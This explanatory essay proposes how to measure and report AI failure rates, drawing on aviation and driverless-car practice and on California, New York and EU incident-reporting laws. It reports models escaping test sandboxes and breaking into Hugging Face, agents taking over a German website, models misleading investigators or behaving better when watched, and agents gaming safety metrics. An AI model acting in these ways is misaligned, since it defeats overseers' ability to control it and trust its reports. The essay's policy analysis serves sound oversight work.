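Driving is also a single task, yet the human injury rate varied more than threefold between Phoenix and San Francisco with the choice of streets. Language models do many different tasks, and no unit of use measures them all as well as a mile measures driving.

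A crash also leaves evidence that the operator doesn't control, such as a damaged car or an injured person, which matters because operators may not be candid. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* cites a 2023 news report that California had suspended Cruise's robotaxis and accused the company of lying about crash footage. A chatbot's bad advice often leaves no such evidence.

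## Who collects AI failure reports, and what they could be used for

American driverless car operators all send their crash reports to the same regulator. Most failures of chatbots and agents stay in the logs of the company that runs them, where they may go unnoticed. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require reports, but only of serious incidents.

### What the law requires

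California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its text is in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act borrows many of SB 53's definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For the EU's AI Act, the table describes the rules for general-purpose models, as reported in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

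| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| What companies must report | "Critical safety incidents" | "Critical safety incidents" | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to believe it happened | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |

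Both states also require developers to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is the only kind that requires no harm. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

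State officials confirmed that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fell below this threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI's models had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The statute excludes only deception, and only in tests meant to elicit it, though KQED says it expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The requirement for death, injury or catastrophic harm was probably the bigger obstacle to covering the break-in.

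None of the 334 turbofan shutdowns recorded in 2012 did serious harm, so California's definition would have excluded all of them.

The European threshold is lower, but Euractiv reports that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, gives signatories more specific reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

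Companies still have to decide which incidents qualify for reporting. OpenAI sent the Commission a report about an incident in May in which thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). It also notified the EU about an incident involving Hugging Face, but filed no formal report on one involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future cases may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about the Act's scope. Any total the AI Office published would therefore partly depend on how each company had interpreted the law.

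The AI Office can also request information. It sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed these to December 2027 and August 2028.

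California's first official figures are due from January 1, 2027, and New York's from January 2028. Both states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, so readers won't be able to match incidents to a company or model version. The underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials can share them with legislators, but CalMatters (2025) notes that even those copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. If the first Californian total is zero, readers will learn little from it about how safe AI was in 2026, since the year's best-known break-in didn't qualify.

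Several groups want to lower the threshold for reporting AI incidents. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) urged governments to help companies share information about near misses as well as accidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, would make reports of near misses mandatory and include incidents during training, testing and internal use. The brief notes that the public learned of the recent break-ins from AI companies, their victims, government testers and independent researchers. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, from the Governor of California, announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, which gives California a reason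 to collect reports of more than rare disasters.

### Why public databases don't give a rate

Volunteer and international projects already collect milder failures. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which has been public since 2020 and relies largely on news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify AI incidents in the news. Both are useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, but neither has data on how much people used the systems involved.

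Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a year, of which 1,000 go badly wrong, and journalists report on 5% of those. A database of these reports gains 50 cases. The next year the chatbot has 300 million conversations, of which 1,500 go badly wrong, and journalists, now more interested in AI, report on 10%. The database gains 150 cases. The number of new cases has tripled even though the failure rate has halved, from 10 per million conversations to 5.

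Journalists also choose cases for their news value, so they cover an agent that hacks another company but probably not a thousand slightly wrong tax calculations.

Even well-known incidents can be hard to count. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an unknown attacker had broken in, and OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible. A database that failed to connect the two announcements would count them as two incidents. The German case could be one incident or thousands, depending on whether the database counts websites or agents.

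Missing cases are a bigger problem. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped from their test environments, and warned that other developers' silence didn't mean they had no such cases. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that developers soon found similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A database based on news stories would have shown a sudden rise in incidents that summer, partly because companies had started looking for them.

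### What a useful report would contain

California's reporting form collects the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's will collect the same four things, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. That may be enough to alert an official to an emergency, but calculating a failure rate requires at least the following:

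| Item | What the company would record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model, instructions, tools and safeguards in use | One total would mix failures from before and after an update |
| Event class | A category from a fixed list, such as "unauthorised deletion" | Companies would count different things |
| Severity | The harm done, and any worse harm narrowly avoided | A wrong refund would count as much as a lost database |
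| Exposure | All tasks of that kind in the period, including successful ones | Growing use would look like worsening reliability |
| Detection method | Complaint, automatic scan or random audit, with an estimate of how many failures it catches | Better detection would look like more failures |

The detection method is easy to overlook, but it affects the recorded failure rate. Suppose two providers each run 40 million agent tasks in three months, and each provider's agents make 20 unauthorised deletions. One provider scans its logs and finds 12. The other relies on complaints and learns of two. Their recorded rates are 0.3 and 0.05 per million tasks, so the provider relying on complaints seems six times safer. If they also reported that their methods catch about 60% and 10% of deletions, respectively, readers could calculate that the true rate was about 0.5 per million tasks for both.

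Exposure, meaning how much people use a company's systems, needs to be reported regularly, as engine makers do in their monthly reports to the FAA, because a company with no incidents would never fill in an incident form. It could possibly be added to the summaries of certain risk assessments that SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state, normally every three months. New York's new office could probably go further without a new law, because it has the power to add reporting requirements. GovAI's seven recommendations cover investigations, data preservation and repairs, but none of them covers reporting exposure.

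Developers of downloadable models can't see how people use the models, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and run AI. Airlines report how jet engines perform in use. A business that builds a customer service agent on a downloaded model could report on the model in the same way, but someone running the model on a laptop has little reason to report anything, and nobody knows how many tasks such people run.

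Matias and Zhang also criticise laws that decide which models to cover by how much computing was used to train them. Both states set the threshold at 10^26 operations. As training becomes more efficient, a model below that threshold could be as capable as one above it, and the threshold doesn't account for whether an agent can act alone or use dangerous tools. It would make more sense to choose which systems to include in a failure rate by what they can do.

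### Air crash investigators as a model

Counts can show that a failure is becoming more common, but people still have to investigate why. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) argues that the people who govern AI safety should learn from air crash investigators, nicknamed tin kickers. Macrae contrasts the dystopias people imagine for AI with the gradual way aviation became safer. His examples are hidden faults in widely used systems, such as a diagnostic AI whose biases affect many patients' care, or a weakness in how driverless cars perceive the road.

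Copies of an AI system share faults, so explaining one failure may let the developer prevent it for every user. Air crash investigators are independent of the airline and the manufacturer, and their job is to prevent future accidents, not to punish anyone.

AI has had only a partial equivalent. Anthropic voluntarily invited METR to investigate its break-ins independently, and METR agreed. GovAI says that voluntary investigations of cases such as Hugging Face produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. It adds that EU rules don't require an outside investigation, and it recommends making independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

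It also recommends that regulators specify which data developers must keep. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January break-in, so deleting logs after six months would have destroyed the evidence.

AI investigators would face a difficulty that crash investigators don't, because the system they are investigating might mislead them. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators would therefore have to check an agent's account of its actions against an independent log.

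### Secrecy, liability and privacy

AI companies may not want rivals to know how much people use their products or how often those products fail. The three big jet engine makers overcame a similar reluctance and pooled data on their worst failures. Because there were only three companies, a few engineers could agree on definitions, and each company could see whether its rivals were contributing. The engine makers also had less to hide, because the airlines already knew about the failures. An AI provider usually runs its own system, so it may be the only one that knows when the system fails.

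There are more AI developers than large engine makers, and their products are less alike. A burst turbine disk is much the same failure in any jet engine, but one AI company's "failed task" might be a bad essay and another's a broken website. There are even more builders of agents, since developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, according to Matias and Zhang. Pooling failure reports would be easiest among the few largest laboratories and for a narrow class of events, such as agents entering outside systems without permission.

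Companies have another reason not to report failures, because a report could help someone sue them. American aviation deals with this partly by keeping efforts to learn from failures separate from punishment. NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Courts can't admit accident investigators' conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

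AI regulators could copy these protections more easily than the shared database, because the protections don't depend on having few manufacturers. New York has so far relied on fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines work best when a regulator can learn of an incident without the company's report. Otherwise, a company might risk less by saying nothing. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest reducing the burden of filing reports. GovAI proposes testing legal protection for early, candid reports. Such protection should probably exclude companies that report late or leave out important facts, or it would become a way to escape responsibility.

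Privacy is mainly an obstacle to investigations. A provider could publish a failure rate without revealing any conversations, because a rate requires only counts. But an investigator might need to read the conversation, which could include a user's medical history or a company's secrets. American aviation investigators can listen to cockpit voice recordings and publish relevant parts of the transcripts, but the law prevents them from releasing the audio. AI investigators would need similar limits, and stronger ones when the user is a member of the public who, unlike a pilot, hasn't agreed to be recorded as part of their job.

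### Letting an agent do more as its record improves

A trustworthy failure rate could also help decide how much an agent may do without supervision, much as the shutdown rate helps decide which routes twin-engine aircraft may fly under ETOPS. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, and that an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a closed trial into real work. They don't propose specific thresholds.

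An agent might start by proposing actions for a person to approve, then take easily reversed actions alone, and finally work unattended. During the first stage, the company would have to count the bad actions that people blocked, since the agent would have taken those if it were working alone. This assumes that the agent behaves the same with and without a supervisor, which is a safe assumption for an engine. A model, however, might behave better when it detects that someone is checking.

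The right threshold depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a shop's agent handles 100,000 tasks a year, and the owner can accept $5,000 in losses from its mistakes. If the worst it can do is issue a wrong refund costing $50, the owner can tolerate 100 mistakes a year, or one in 1,000 tasks. By the rule of three, about 11 days of work (3,000 tasks) without a mistake would be enough to show that the agent meets this threshold.

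If the agent can delete a database and cause a $500,000 loss, the owner can tolerate only one deletion in 100 years, or one in 10 million tasks. Showing that the agent meets this limit would take 30 million tasks without a deletion, or 300 years. A provider with 1,000 such customers could collect the same evidence in less than four months, as long as the provider didn't change the agent in that time and all the customers had set it up in much the same way.

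The shop owner knows what a failure costs but has too little data to estimate how often failures happen. The provider has that data, but it profits from a lenient threshold. A regulator could set minimum standards, as the FAA did for engines, but it would need separate standards for refunds, medical advice and computer administration. California's November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing of AI systems. A recently signed state law, SB 813, creates a framework for organisations that could do some of the checking.

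Once a rate determines what a company may sell, the company has a reason to manipulate it. Suppose an agent has broken its rules 20 times in 100,000 tasks, or once in 5,000, and the limit is one in 10,000. The provider could have it look up shop opening hours 900,000 times without a violation. The rate would fall to one in 50,000, and the agent would pass without having improved. Separate rates for each kind of task would prevent this, but not other tricks. For example, if user-approved actions don't count as violations, the agent could ask for blanket permission at the start of every job.

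Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that people can game their metrics, and that companies might use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. They also point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

A harder problem is that a good record on routine tasks is weak evidence about rare, severe harm. Suppose an agent completes a million tasks without a disaster, but only one task in 10,000 gave it an opportunity to cause one. The record then contains only 100 relevant tests, and by the rule of three, the agent could still cause a disaster up to 3% of the time when it has the opportunity. If it is then given a job in which one task in ten offers such an opportunity, it might cause as many as three disasters per 1,000 tasks. Applying the rule to all million routine tasks would have given an upper limit of three per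 million.

Mild and severe engine failures often start the same way. A broken blade usually stays inside the engine but occasionally escapes, so engineers can use a count of broken blades to help estimate the risk of an escape. It is less clear that an AI agent's small mistakes predict its large ones. An agent that never miscalculates a refund might still break into another company's computers when it can't finish a task any other way.

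Tests that deliberately create dangerous situations can supply some of the missing evidence, though the agent may recognise them as tests. The shop owner can also limit the damage. With a backup that the agent can't reach, a deletion might cost $5,000 in lost work instead of $500,000. The owner could then tolerate one deletion a year, or one in 100,000 tasks, and the provider with 1,000 similar customers might need little more than a day to show that the agent meets this threshold.
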